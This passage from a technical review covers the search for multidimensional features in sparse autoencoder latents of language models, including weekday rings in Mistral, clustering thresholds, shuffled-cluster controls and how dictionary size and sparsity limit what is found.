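- There may simply not be many.

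The results don't show which of these explanations are correct, because nobody knows how many such features either model has. The first is plausible given the unexplained clusters near the top of the GPT-2 ranking. The second would also make a search that plots two dimensions at a time less effective, since a hollow sphere projected onto any plane looks like a filled disk. The third is also plausible, because cosine similarity misses features that an SAE captures compactly or tiles coarsely.

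### How redundant are typical clusters?

If many of the other clusters were also multidimensional features spread over too many latents, they should contain more latents than dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi measured this in June 2026 on the same GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs. They clustered the decoder vectors with spectral clustering for GPT-2 and connected components at a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral. For each cluster with more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

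Dalili and Mahdavi read this as a sign that low-dimensional structure is spread over several latents that switch on and off separately. The ratios are less impressive when compared with a suitable baseline. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so ten perpendicular vectors vary equally in nine directions. Eight of these are needed to reach 80%, which gives a ratio of 1.25 without any redundancy. Ten vectors that all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other also give 1.25, because subtracting the mean removes what they share. For small clusters the baseline can be as high as 1.5. Mistral's median is only a little above this range and GPT-2's is clearly above it, while seven latents spaced evenly around a flat circle would score 3.5.

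The typical cluster is somewhat compressible but doesn't look like a finely tiled plane. The months in Mistral are probably an exception that the median doesn't show. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The top 12 contribute only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names, so a cluster could contain all 12 and still miss most of the SAE's response to months.

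### Does Mistral use the weekday plane?

A ring in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 calendar arithmetic prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a starting day and a number of days from one to seven. Mistral answers 31 correctly. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answers only 8 correctly, about what guessing would give, so the task can't show whether GPT-2 uses its circle.

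For Mistral, the test works like this:

1. Take the plane that clustering found at layer 8, defined by the second and third components of the weekday cluster's restricted reconstruction.
2. Project the activations on the starting day's token onto the plane. They form a circle.
3. Fit a linear map, called a probe, that sends each day to its proper angle on a circle of radius 1.
4. Run a prompt, say one about Monday, and replace the position in the plane with the position for another day, say Thursday. Set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts.
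5. Let the model finish, and subtract the score (logit) of the answer that would be right for Thursday from the score of the answer that was right for Monday.

A negative difference means the model now gives a higher probability to the answer for the new day. Each unit of difference multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a probe to the top five principal components of the model's activations on these prompts, without using the SAE. They also applied both layer-8 probes, unchanged, to layer 6 to see how well they worked there.

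| Layer-8 probe | Difference at layer 8 | Difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the plane from clustering | -2.01 | -2.32 |
| Trained directly on activations | -2.58 | 0.029 |

At layer 8, the clustering plane shifts the odds by a factor of about 7.5, compared with about 13 for the directly trained probe. At layer 6, only the clustering plane still works. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. The directly trained probe may have relied on details of the prompts at layer 8 that look different at layer 6.

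This is good evidence that the plane carries the starting day in a form that Mistral can use. The test replaces everything else in that activation with an average, so no other information there about the particular day can explain the result. The result is also the most direct link in the 2024 work between a cluster of latents and a model's behaviour, since the clustering used no weekday labels. People supplied labels afterwards, when they recognised the cluster, chose two of its components and fitted the probe.

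The test covers only one feature, in one model, on one kind of question. Both baselines were trained probes, so the results don't show how well planes from unrelated clusters would do. Most importantly, the test only moves the activation between seven known positions, so it would succeed equally well if the model stored seven separate points that happened to lie on a ring.

### A ring, or seven points?

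Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days in their SAE plots sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. Chris Olah suggested looking for values in between, so they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the main weekday plane. The activations for the early phrases shifted towards Monday and those for the late phrases towards Wednesday, as expected if the representation is a continuous circle.

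They also moved the activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle, this time using a directly trained probe at layer 5. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle, so they concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. But seven separate points could produce the same result. If the model gives each day a score that rises in that day's direction, the highest-scoring day changes only at lines that meet at the centre and divide the plane into seven wedges.

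Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activations from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This result isn't conclusive either, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so the probabilities would also change smoothly between two unrelated states.

More recent work suggests that the model represents the weekdays as separate states. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fits a smooth closed curve through the weekdays and measures how sensitive the model is to small movements along it. The sensitivity rises in each of the seven gaps between neighbouring days, as you would expect if each gap contained a boundary. The paper concludes that the regions between the days don't hold meaningful intermediate values.

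The paper doesn't dismiss the circle, however, and it considers other explanations. The pattern might depend on how the curve fills the gaps, and the scores of the day names account for much of it but not all. Weekdays are also an unusually hard case for continuity, since there are only seven of them. The result is compatible with the "very early" experiment, because an activation can lean towards a neighbouring day without the midpoint between two days meaning anything.

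This weakens the best-known example more than it weakens the clustering method, which did find a plane that Mistral uses. Researchers still dispute whether that plane contains one cyclic feature or seven related ones.

### Comparing clusters with shuffled ones

The 2024 searches had no control group. Levinson added one in the 2026 search of Gemma-2-9B, which looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents (simplexes) instead of circles. Each corner would represent one hidden state of the text, and a point inside would represent the model's uncertainty about which state applies. A point halfway between two corners would mean the model gives each of those two states a probability of one half.

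Levinson clustered the latents of one SAE by shared subspace, computed each cluster's restricted reconstruction, and fitted shapes with two to seven corners to it. Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 latents looked like good candidates, eleven with three corners and two with four. As a control, Levinson shuffled the same latents into random clusters of the same sizes and repeated the screening. Three of the shuffled clusters passed. If real and shuffled clusters were equally likely to pass, a split of 13 to 3 or better in favour of the real ones would happen about 1% of the time. Judging by the control, though, around three of the thirteen candidates could be accidents.

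The next test checked whether a point's position in the shape predicts the model's next token better than any single latent does. If each latent only covers its own region, the best latent should predict the token as well as position does. Five of the thirteen real clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three shuffled clusters did. Levinson treats this contrast as the central result.

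The comparison with shuffled clusters is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only three of them. If five passes were assigned at random among the sixteen clusters, all three shuffled clusters would fail 29% of the time. The shuffled clusters, with 17, 47 and 51 latents, were also mostly larger than the real candidates, which made it harder for them to beat their best single latent. And a position in a triangle is two independent numbers, so it could predict better than any one latent even if the cluster combined two unrelated features. Levinson raises a similar worry about the cluster with the clearest predictive advantage, whose 26 latents may mix several overlapping distinctions.

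In the third test, which was causal, Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had a second language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Eight real clusters had descriptions clear enough to try this. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the shuffled clusters' scores ranged from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one real cluster scored higher than the best shuffled cluster.

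That cluster has six latents and seems to track grammatical person, with corners for the third, first and second person. It is also one of the five clusters that passed the prediction test, which makes it the best-supported candidate. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, and the steering effect lies along the line between the other two corners. A single direction from first to third person could explain that, and Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from the search for this reason.

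In all thirteen real clusters, the model's predictions differed more between corners than within them. The same was true of the shuffled control clusters, so this result does not count as evidence for the real ones. The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral are easier to check than the Gemma triangles because everyone agrees on the order of the months, while there are no agreed labels for "syntactic complexity" or "register". Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that progress needs datasets with reliable labels for such properties.

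### The search in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues searched layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, using an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 64 fire on an average token. They grouped the latents by their Ising couplings instead of their directions. The search recovered three manifolds that they had already studied with labelled sentences: temperature, colours and political bias. Each appeared as its own community with a coherent shape.

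The search also found a structure the researchers hadn't been looking for. Its points are ordered by uncertainty in scientific writing, meaning how much measurement error or imprecision the text describes. If this holds up, it helps justify searching without supervision, because few people would have thought to write template sentences for it. Goodfire, where the work was done, shows several more examples in its article and says the richness and specificity of Llama's geometry surprised the researchers.

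The evidence for the new manifold is a plot and its interpretation. The steering experiments in the same paper show that Llama's output depends on the manifolds for temperature, age, years, colours and days, but they did not test the uncertainty scale. They also moved activations along principal components of the labelled sentences, not along subspaces that the search had found. A natural next step would be to run a causal test like the one for Mistral's weekday plane, by moving an activation along the uncertainty scale and checking whether the model describes a measurement as more or less exact.

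The success rate is hard to compare with the earlier one because Engels and colleagues reported how many clusters they inspected and how few were clear, while Bhalla and colleagues present selected successes. Bhalla's group assembled nine labelled manifolds, including days and years, and names three of them as recovered. Goodfire describes the search as a clear success but doesn't consider grouping latents after training the most efficient approach.

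### Which score separates known groups?

Before the search, Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores for a pair of latents: the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, the Ising coupling, conditional co-activation, pointwise mutual information and the Pearson correlation between the latents' strengths. They scored all pairs of the nine latents from their test of decoder directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. A good score should be high for the 9 pairs within a manifold and low for the 27 pairs across manifolds.

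Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. Nine latents can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so a clean separation is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only nine latents and no numerical measure of success, the test can't show whether Ising couplings or conditional co-activation works better.

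The choice of manifolds also made the test easy, because colours, days and temperatures tend to come up in different texts. A score that detected only shared topics would separate them too. Conditional co-activation, which corrects for neither topics nor chance, did about as well as the Ising model. A harder test would be to separate the latents for days from those for months, because days and months appear in the same sentences.

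Conditional co-activation gives high scores only to latents that fire on the same inputs, so its success implies that the top latents of each manifold often fire together. The test therefore didn't include the case where the latents of one manifold exclude each other, which is where the Ising model has the strongest theoretical advantage.

Pearson correlation may have failed because it gives low scores to pairs of latents with very different firing rates. Suppose one latent fires on 100 tokens in a million, and another fires on 10,000, including all of those 100. The probability that the second fires when the first does is 1, but the correlation between their on/off states is only 0.10.

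Cosine similarity also scored lowest in a later paper, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), which clustered 2,048 latents of a GPT-2 SAE in three ways and checked whether each cluster contained latents for the same kind of token, such as letters or symbols. Clusters were 75.4% pure when based on decoder cosine, 76.0% when based on which tokens occur near each other when a latent fires, and 85.4% when based on simple token counts. The breakdown suggests that symbols dominated every cosine cluster. If so, the first two figures mean very little, because 75.4% is just the share of symbol latents in the sample, and a single cluster containing every latent would have scored the same. Token type also has no bearing on whether a cluster forms a circle.

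Cosine similarity failed in Llama, although it found the days and months in two other models. HDBSCAN, which also used cosine similarity, found the days in GPT-2 again. The results may differ because the Llama test required a manifold's top three latents to resemble each other directly, while the searches could link latents through a chain of similar ones. The SAEs also differed. According to Dalili and Mahdavi's figures, the Mistral SAE has 285 latents active on an average token, over four times as many as the Llama SAE.

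The 2024 successes show that cosine similarity finds some features, but not how many it missed. The same is true of the Ising search. Comparing the two fairly would mean running both on the same SAE and counting how many manifolds from a fixed list each one recovers. The nine labelled manifolds in Llama would be enough to start with.

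## How much do thresholds and cluster counts change the result?

Every clustering method needs the user to set at least one number, such as a similarity threshold or a number of clusters. Engels and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in Mistral 7B by repeating their nearest-neighbour clustering with different values of the neighbour count k and the similarity threshold τ. For each combination, they found the cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to the weekday cluster from their main search (k = 2, τ = 0.5). Jaccard similarity is the number of latents in both clusters divided by the number in at least one.

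The result depends on the threshold τ. When τ is low, all the latents end up in one cluster, so the weekdays don't stand out. In a middle range, which the paper describes as reasonably stable, the method isolates the weekday cluster. When τ is high, every latent is its own cluster. The value of k made very little difference.

So finding the weekday cluster doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right τ. The sweep is less informative about the search for other features, because it tracked only one, which the researchers had already recognised. Other features may have a different middle range, or none. The reference cluster also came from the method being tested, so the score at k = 2 and τ = 0.5 is 1 by construction, even if that cluster lacks some weekday latents.

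### When unrelated latents merge

Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 0.016 for Mistral (d = 4,096). If the 65,536 decoder vectors of the Mistral SAE pointed in random directions, the highest cosine among their 2.1 billion pairs would be about 0.10. For the roughly 25,000 latents of the GPT-2 SAE, it would be about 0.21. Random directions would therefore produce no edges at τ = 0.5.

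At much lower thresholds, chance edges do appear, and a single one is enough to merge two clusters. Large clusters are the most likely to merge this way because there are more pairs of latents between them. Two clusters of 8 latents have 64 pairs between them, while two clusters of 1,000 have a million. With random directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, you would expect one edge between the large clusters at τ = 0.074, but τ would have to fall to 0.034 before you would expect one between the small clusters. Each merger creates an even larger cluster, so the collapse is abrupt once it starts. In a random dictionary of this size, a giant cluster begins to form at a τ of about 0.065, where the average latent has one edge. For GPT-2, this happens at about 0.14.

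Limiting each latent to two neighbours doesn't prevent this. If every latent linked to two others at random, the whole graph would almost certainly be connected. At middle values of τ, however, the threshold removes nearly all links between unrelated latents, and a larger k mostly adds links inside groups that are already connected. This is probably why k mattered so little.

Real dictionaries should collapse at higher thresholds than random ones, because many of their latents have related meanings and similar directions. At τ = 0.5, the Mistral search already produced clusters of up to 1,000 latents. A cluster that large is more likely to be a chain of loosely related latents than one low-dimensional feature.

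Bhalla and colleagues calculate the middle range of thresholds exactly for a different kind of dictionary, in which each latent is a point on a manifold instead of a direction. Suppose every point on a manifold has a latent within a distance ε, every latent is within ε of its manifold, and different manifolds are at least δ apart. If you link all latents within a distance r of each other, the connected components match the manifolds for any r between 2ε and δ − 2ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 0.3 and the same δ, there is no such range, because the latents are too sparse for the distance between the manifolds.

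This result doesn't apply directly to SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues also show that point-like latents can't separate manifolds that a network adds together, because each point then represents a combination of values on several manifolds. For an SAE, the middle range has to come from the angles between decoder vectors.

### When a circle stays in one piece

If n latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n). The threshold method puts them all in one cluster only if this similarity is at least τ. At τ = 0.5, neighbours can be at most 60° apart, so the circle needs at least six latents.

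Real circles are probably easier to keep together than this, because the point clouds from GPT-2 and Mistral look more like cones than flat rings. The restricted reconstruction can have a cone's third dimension only if the decoder vectors have it too. The simplest explanation is that they share a component perpendicular to the plane of the ring.

Let s be the fraction of each decoder vector's squared length that lies along this shared component. Two latents at an angle φ around the ring then have a cosine similarity of

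s + (1 − s) cos φ

With s = 0.5, the similarity of neighbouring latents on a seven-latent weekday ring rises from 0.62 to 0.81. Even for latents three days apart it rises from -0.90 to 0.05. Fewer latents are therefore enough to keep the ring connected:

| τ | Latents needed, flat circle (s = 0) | Latents needed, cone (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 |
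| 0.9 | 14 | 10 |

These are best cases, because they assume even spacing. Twelve latents at random positions on a flat circle leave an average of 1.6 gaps wider than 60 degrees, and two such gaps split the circle into two clusters at τ = 0.5.

A shared component can also narrow the range of thresholds that work, if other features share it too. Latents for days and months, for example, might all have a component for calendar words in general. If the two rings otherwise lie in perpendicular planes, every day latent has a cosine of s with every month latent. τ then has to be above s to separate the two features, and at most s + 0.62(1 − s) to keep a seven-latent weekday ring together. The usable range is 0 to 0.62 when s is 0, and 0.5 to 0.81 when s is 0.5, which is half as wide.

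One threshold may therefore not suit the whole dictionary. If the calendar latents have s = 0.65, separating days from months takes a τ above 0.65. But a flat seven-latent ring elsewhere splits at any τ above 0.62, so no single threshold recovers both. This is another reason a search at τ = 0.5 might find only a few features.

Clarke and colleagues capped the size of the largest component instead of fixing a threshold. This lets the threshold adapt to each SAE, but the threshold for the whole dictionary then depends on which latents merge first.

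### How many clusters to ask for

Other methods replace the threshold with a different setting, and researchers have tested these less:

| Search | Setting | Value | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Neighbour count and τ | 2 and 0.5 | A range of both, scored on the weekdays |
| Engels and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Number of clusters | 1,000 | None reported |
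| Levinson, Gemma-2-9B | Number of clusters | 512 and 768 | Only these two |
| Bhalla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Criterion for keeping Ising couplings | 0.5 | None reported |

In spectral clustering, the number of clusters fixes their average size. The GPT-2 search averaged about 25 latents per cluster. If there are too few clusters, unrelated features share a cluster and their restricted reconstructions mix. If there are too many, the algorithm splits features that belong together. In the synthetic test with two circles, asking for four clusters instead of two would have cut at least one circle into arcs, and someone looking at an arc might not recognise it as part of a cyclic feature.

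The number of clusters is usually chosen by looking for a jump in the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. In the earlier example of six latents in two planes, the jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which correctly gives two clusters. A real SAE has features of many sizes with weak links between them, so there may be no clear jump.

Levinson divided the 16,384 latents of the Gemma SAE into 512 clusters in one run and 768 in another, which gives average sizes of 32 and 21 latents. The 512-cluster run produced eight of the thirteen candidates, with a median size of 20 latents, and the 768-cluster run produced the other five, with a median size of 6. Four of the five candidates that passed the prediction test came from the 512-cluster run, but the best-supported candidate, the six-latent cluster for grammatical person, came from the 768-cluster run. A search with only 512 clusters would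 have missed it, at least in that form.

Some descriptions recur across the two runs. Both runs produced a triangle for "syntactic complexity", with 22 latents in the coarser run and 4 in the finer one. Only the larger triangle passed the prediction test. The smaller one could be part of the larger, or a different group with a similar label. Levinson pooled the candidates from the two runs instead of matching them, so the results don't show which.

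HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size, not a number of clusters. The search that found an eight-latent weekday cluster in GPT-2 used a minimum of 3. With a minimum of 10, HDBSCAN would have labelled those latents as noise or left them inside a larger cluster.

### The resolution of Louvain and Leiden

For community detection, the main setting is the resolution γ. *ISBC* (2026) describes a method that turns text embeddings into a few on/off units and clusters these units by how often they are on together. It includes a small test of how sensitive Leiden is to γ. Leiden found two communities at γ = 0.5, the same three at 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and four at both 1.5 and 2. At each value, all random seeds gave identical results. These results are stable, but the graph had only 43 edges. An SAE's graph can have millions, so stability there needs to be tested separately.

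Some researchers run Leiden with a different objective from modularity, called the constant Potts model. *More sophisticated is not always better* (2025), which clusters molecular simulations, explains how it works. The algorithm maximises

Σ [ e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

where e_c is the total similarity inside cluster c and n_c is the number of members. A cluster raises the total only if the average similarity of its pairs exceeds γ, although individual pairs can fall below it.

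This objective is poorly suited to rings if the similarity is plain cosine. For n vectors spaced evenly around a flat circle centered at the origin, the cosines of all pairs add up to −n/2, so they average −1/(n − 1). For seven weekday latents the average is −0.17, so no positive γ would keep them in one cluster. If half of each vector's squared length is in a shared component, the average rises to 0.42. Clustering by connected components avoids this problem because it doesn't use the similarities of distant pairs.

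Removing weak edges first and giving the rest a weight of 1 helps only partly. According to *Similarity-Weighted Leiden-CPM Clustering of a 7.4-Million-Node Biomedical Citation Graph* (2026), adding a node with a single edge into a cluster of n_c nodes changes the score by 1 − γn_c. A chain therefore stops growing once it has 1/γ nodes, which is 10 at γ = 0.1. Raising γ from 0.0001 to 0.95 in that study left more nodes unclustered. A ring of latents that link only to their neighbours is almost a chain, so a high γ would cut it into short pieces.

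The same γ can also give different numbers of clusters on different graphs. In a comparison of methods for clustering cells, *Reproducible quantum clustering for single-cell transcriptome atlases* (2026) found that one resolution gave 21 clusters on one method's graph and 14 to 16 on the others' graphs of the same data. The paper recommends matching the number of clusters rather than γ. The same advice applies to comparing cosine similarities with Ising couplings on one SAE, because a difference in cluster size could otherwise look like a difference in quality.

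### How many links to keep

Researchers often discard weak edges before running Louvain or Leiden, and the share of pairs they keep varies widely. With k = 2, the Mistral search kept at most 131,072 edges, or 0.006% of all pairs. The study that used clusters of latents to predict the effects of preference data kept 1%, a share over 160 times as large.

A cutoff for co-firing should depend on the amount of text as well as the similarity score, because more unrelated pairs pass by chance when there is less text. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) clustered individual neurons by the correlation of their activations over 1,000 contexts, and dropped correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. With 1,000 independent samples, the measured correlation between two unrelated neurons would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly one unrelated pair in 600 would pass this cutoff by chance, compared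 with almost none at 10,000 samples.

The number of Ising couplings that survive depends on the setting of the extended Bayesian information criterion. Bhalla and colleagues used 0.5, following an established procedure. In the earlier example with a million samples and 512 latents, a coupling has to raise a latent's log-likelihood by about 10 to survive at that setting, compared with about 7 at a setting of 0 and about 13 at a setting of 1.

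This choice matters most for rare features and barely affects common ones. In the earlier example, 100 coincidences were expected between the Monday and Thursday latents and none were observed, so their coupling would remain at any of these settings. If only 9 coincidences were expected, the coupling would remain at a setting of 0 but not at 0.5.

This criterion may be too strict for large graphs. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) reports that it and BIC, a simpler related criterion, tended to remove too many links when there were more than about 100 variables. The paper instead chose the penalty by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Its models were for normally distributed variables, so the result may not apply to Ising models. If it does, using this criterion on an SAE with thousands of latents could split real groups.

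### Measuring how long a candidate persists

Since no single setting suits every feature, it makes sense to repeat the search over a range of settings and record which candidates survive. None of the searches in the table did this for all of their candidates. A workable version has five steps:

1. Choose a range of settings, for example τ from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05, or cluster counts from 500 to 4,000 that double each time. For algorithms with random starting points, use several seeds at each setting.
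2. Take each candidate from the main run, and find the cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to it at every other setting.
3. Count the candidate as present while that similarity stays above 0.5.
4. Report the range of settings over which it is present.
5. Record how it disappears at each end of the range, by splitting or by merging with other latents.

A cutoff of 0.5 guarantees that a match is unique, because any cluster with a similarity above 0.5 contains more than half of the candidate's latents, and two separate clusters can't both do that. Suppose the candidate has eight weekday latents. If lowering τ adds four latents for words like "weekend" and "yesterday" to the cluster, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and the candidate persists. If it adds twelve month latents instead, the similarity falls to 8/20, or 0.40, and the candidate has merged with another feature. Similar matching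 also works between SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found matches in every larger SAE for about 70% of the features of an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents.

Scores for the clustering as a whole are less useful here. The adjusted Rand index, which both the *ISBC* test and the cell study used, measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance. Eight weekday latents form only 28 of the 2.1 billion pairs of latents in the Mistral SAE, so they could all end up in different clusters without visibly changing the index. The neuron study ran Louvain 100 times and kept the clustering with the highest modularity. This reduces the influence of chance at one setting, but it doesn't replace the check because it leaves the other settings untested.

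Single-linkage hierarchical clustering finds the plain threshold method's clusters for every τ in one run. Engels and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement on their algorithm. It starts with each latent in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters with the most similar pair of latents between them. Cutting the resulting tree at similarity τ gives the connected components at that threshold, so the tree shows the thresholds at which a cluster forms and at which it merges into a larger one.

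Persistence is a poor way to rank candidates, however, because it would put groups of near-synonyms at the top and coarsely tiled circles near the bottom. Two near-duplicate latents with a cosine of 0.95 stay together at any τ up to 0.95, whereas a flat ring of six latents appears only once τ falls to 0.5. A short range is a reason to check whether the cluster is an accident of the settings, but a candidate with a long range still needs the tests of shape and causal effect.

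## How do dictionary size, sparsity and retraining change what can be found?

Clustering can only find features that have latents. Which features get latents, and how many each gets, depends on the dictionary size, the number of latents active at a time, and the SAE's random initialization.

### How training divides latents among features

Michaud and colleagues built a simple model of this in 2025. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular. The average loss then splits into one term per feature:

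loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents devoted to it, and L(n) is the loss that remains with n latents. Training amounts to dividing N latents among the features to minimize this sum.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough to capture it, and a second doesn't lower the loss. The best SAE with N latents then gives one to each of the N most common features. If a feature is a manifold, each extra latent tiles it more finely and lowers the loss a little further. The model sets the loss on a feature with n latents to L(n) = n^(−β), so when β is small, the loss falls slowly and keeps falling as many more latents are added. The model also assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α makes the later features rarer.

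In the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another doesn't help. The last latent on each feature must therefore save the same amount, which is proportional to p_i n_i^(−(1+β)). Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The last feature that the SAE discovers gets about one latent. What happens as N grows depends on whether γ is above or below 1:

- If β is above α, γ is below 1. The common features take a shrinking share of the dictionary, and the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, it is about N/4.
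- If β is below α, γ is above 1. The terms i^(−γ) then have a finite sum, however many features there are, so the most common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents. Feature i gets about cNi^(−γ) latents for some constant c. This falls to one at i = (cN)^(1/γ), so the number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the second case is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents discovers about five times as many features. An SAE with a million latents would discover only about 7,500 features and would use about 35% of its latents for the most common one.

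A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The three-millionth feature is about five billion times rarer than the first, so a tiny improvement in reconstructing the first can reduce the loss more than discovering the three-millionth.

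In this regime, common manifolds would form large, dense clusters that are easy to find, and many rarer ones would have no latents. Training a larger SAE would help, but much less than you would expect from its size.

### Are real SAEs in this regime?

The answer depends on α and β, and nobody knows either for a language model. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of -0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and -0.57 in one with 32,000. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7.

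That reading doesn't fit their formula, in which the exponent is −(1+α). Slopes this shallow would put α below zero, and γ would then be below 1 for any β, which is the harmless case. But latent frequencies may be a poor guide to feature frequencies. Tiling flattens the curve, because each latent of a common feature fires only on its own patch.

Their other estimate, an α between 0.07 and 0.34, comes from how fast language models improve with size. It relies on the speculative assumption that the same distribution of features drives both.

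To estimate β, they trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000, and β was about 0.05. That is below all their estimates of α, so features of this shape would cause the problem.

The strongest counter-evidence is the plateau described earlier, at about two latents per dimension, for features that vary in intensity. It appeared in ReLU SAEs and in JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. At that rate, an eight-dimensional feature would take about 16 latents instead of thousands, leaving the rest for other features. Michaud and colleagues add that a manifold that ripples through many extra dimensions might behave differently.

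The Gemma Scope SAEs also show little sign of fine tiling. Latents are more similar to their nearest neighbours than random vectors would be, but few have a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE the researchers inspected, which has about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each of these few latents was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens.

Many of the surviving latents in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold and then lost one latent from each pair when the two came too close. By contrast, a meaningful share of latents in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had near-identical neighbours. These could be duplicates, which the usual sparsity penalty does little to discourage.

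Searching for near-duplicate latents works worst for the shapes that would cause the most trouble. If 10,000 latents were placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions, a typical latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour would be only about 0.94. A dictionary could therefore waste thousands of latents on such a sphere while having few pairs with similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

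### How the active count limits compact groups

The allocation model treats L(n) as given. A feature needs many latents partly for geometric reasons. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a covering theorem in which the minimum number of latents grows as (t/ε)^((p−b)/b). Here p is the feature's dimension, t/ε is its size relative to the permitted error, and b is the number of latents that can fire together (b < p).

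For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the error doubles the minimum number of latents if eight can fire together, multiplies it by 8 if four can, and multiplies it by 32,768 if only one can. If 16 can fire together, 16 latents are enough for any error, or 32 in opposite pairs if strengths can't be negative. Noise and overlap between features weaken the bound because they add to the effective error.

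To see this happen, the researchers trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations in 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four of 256 known features, plus a little noise. For each feature, they counted the latents responsible for 90% of what the SAE reconstructs in its subspace:

| Feature dimension | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents at L0 = 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
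| Latents at L0 = 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained at L0 = 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

At L0 = 64, the SAE uses about two latents per dimension for every feature size tested, the same number that Michaud and colleagues found with a different type of SAE. At L0 = 32, where an average of eight latents are available for each active feature, the SAE still represents features of up to 12 dimensions compactly. At 16 dimensions, it spreads the feature over 647 latents and still reconstructs it badly. Some of those latents may belong mainly to other features, because the count includes any latent that contributes to the feature's subspace.

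A cluster search would fail differently at the two settings. The latents in the compact arrangement are perpendicular or opposite to each other, so cosine similarity doesn't link them. In the collapsed case, many latents may be similar, but even a complete cluster would miss about half of the feature's variation.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested on GPT-2 the extreme case where only one latent is active. They took 726 SAE reconstructions of words about time and approximated each with the best single latent from a pool of N. The largest error fell only slowly as N grew. The reconstructions vary mostly in about ten dimensions, for which the theorem's exponent is 9, so halving the error requires at least 2^9 = 512 times as many latents. The ten dimensions may contain several separate features, since the words included days, months, years and seasons.

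Another of their experiments suggests that the number of active latents (L0) also matters in real models. For each of ten families of words, such as weekdays and colours, they selected up to 24 latents that detect the family and trained a classifier to identify the member from those latents' activation strengths. In GPT-2 TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, accuracy was 52% at L0 = 30, 68% at 60, 84% at 120 and 81% at 240. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate L0, as in the sweep on synthetic manifolds.

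The SAE may have kept the information despite its low score at L0 = 30, because the test counted only latents that fired on at least half of the family's examples. This excludes a latent that fires only on Mondays, so a very sparse SAE could represent every weekday perfectly and still score low.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask studied this by moving latents between SAEs. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

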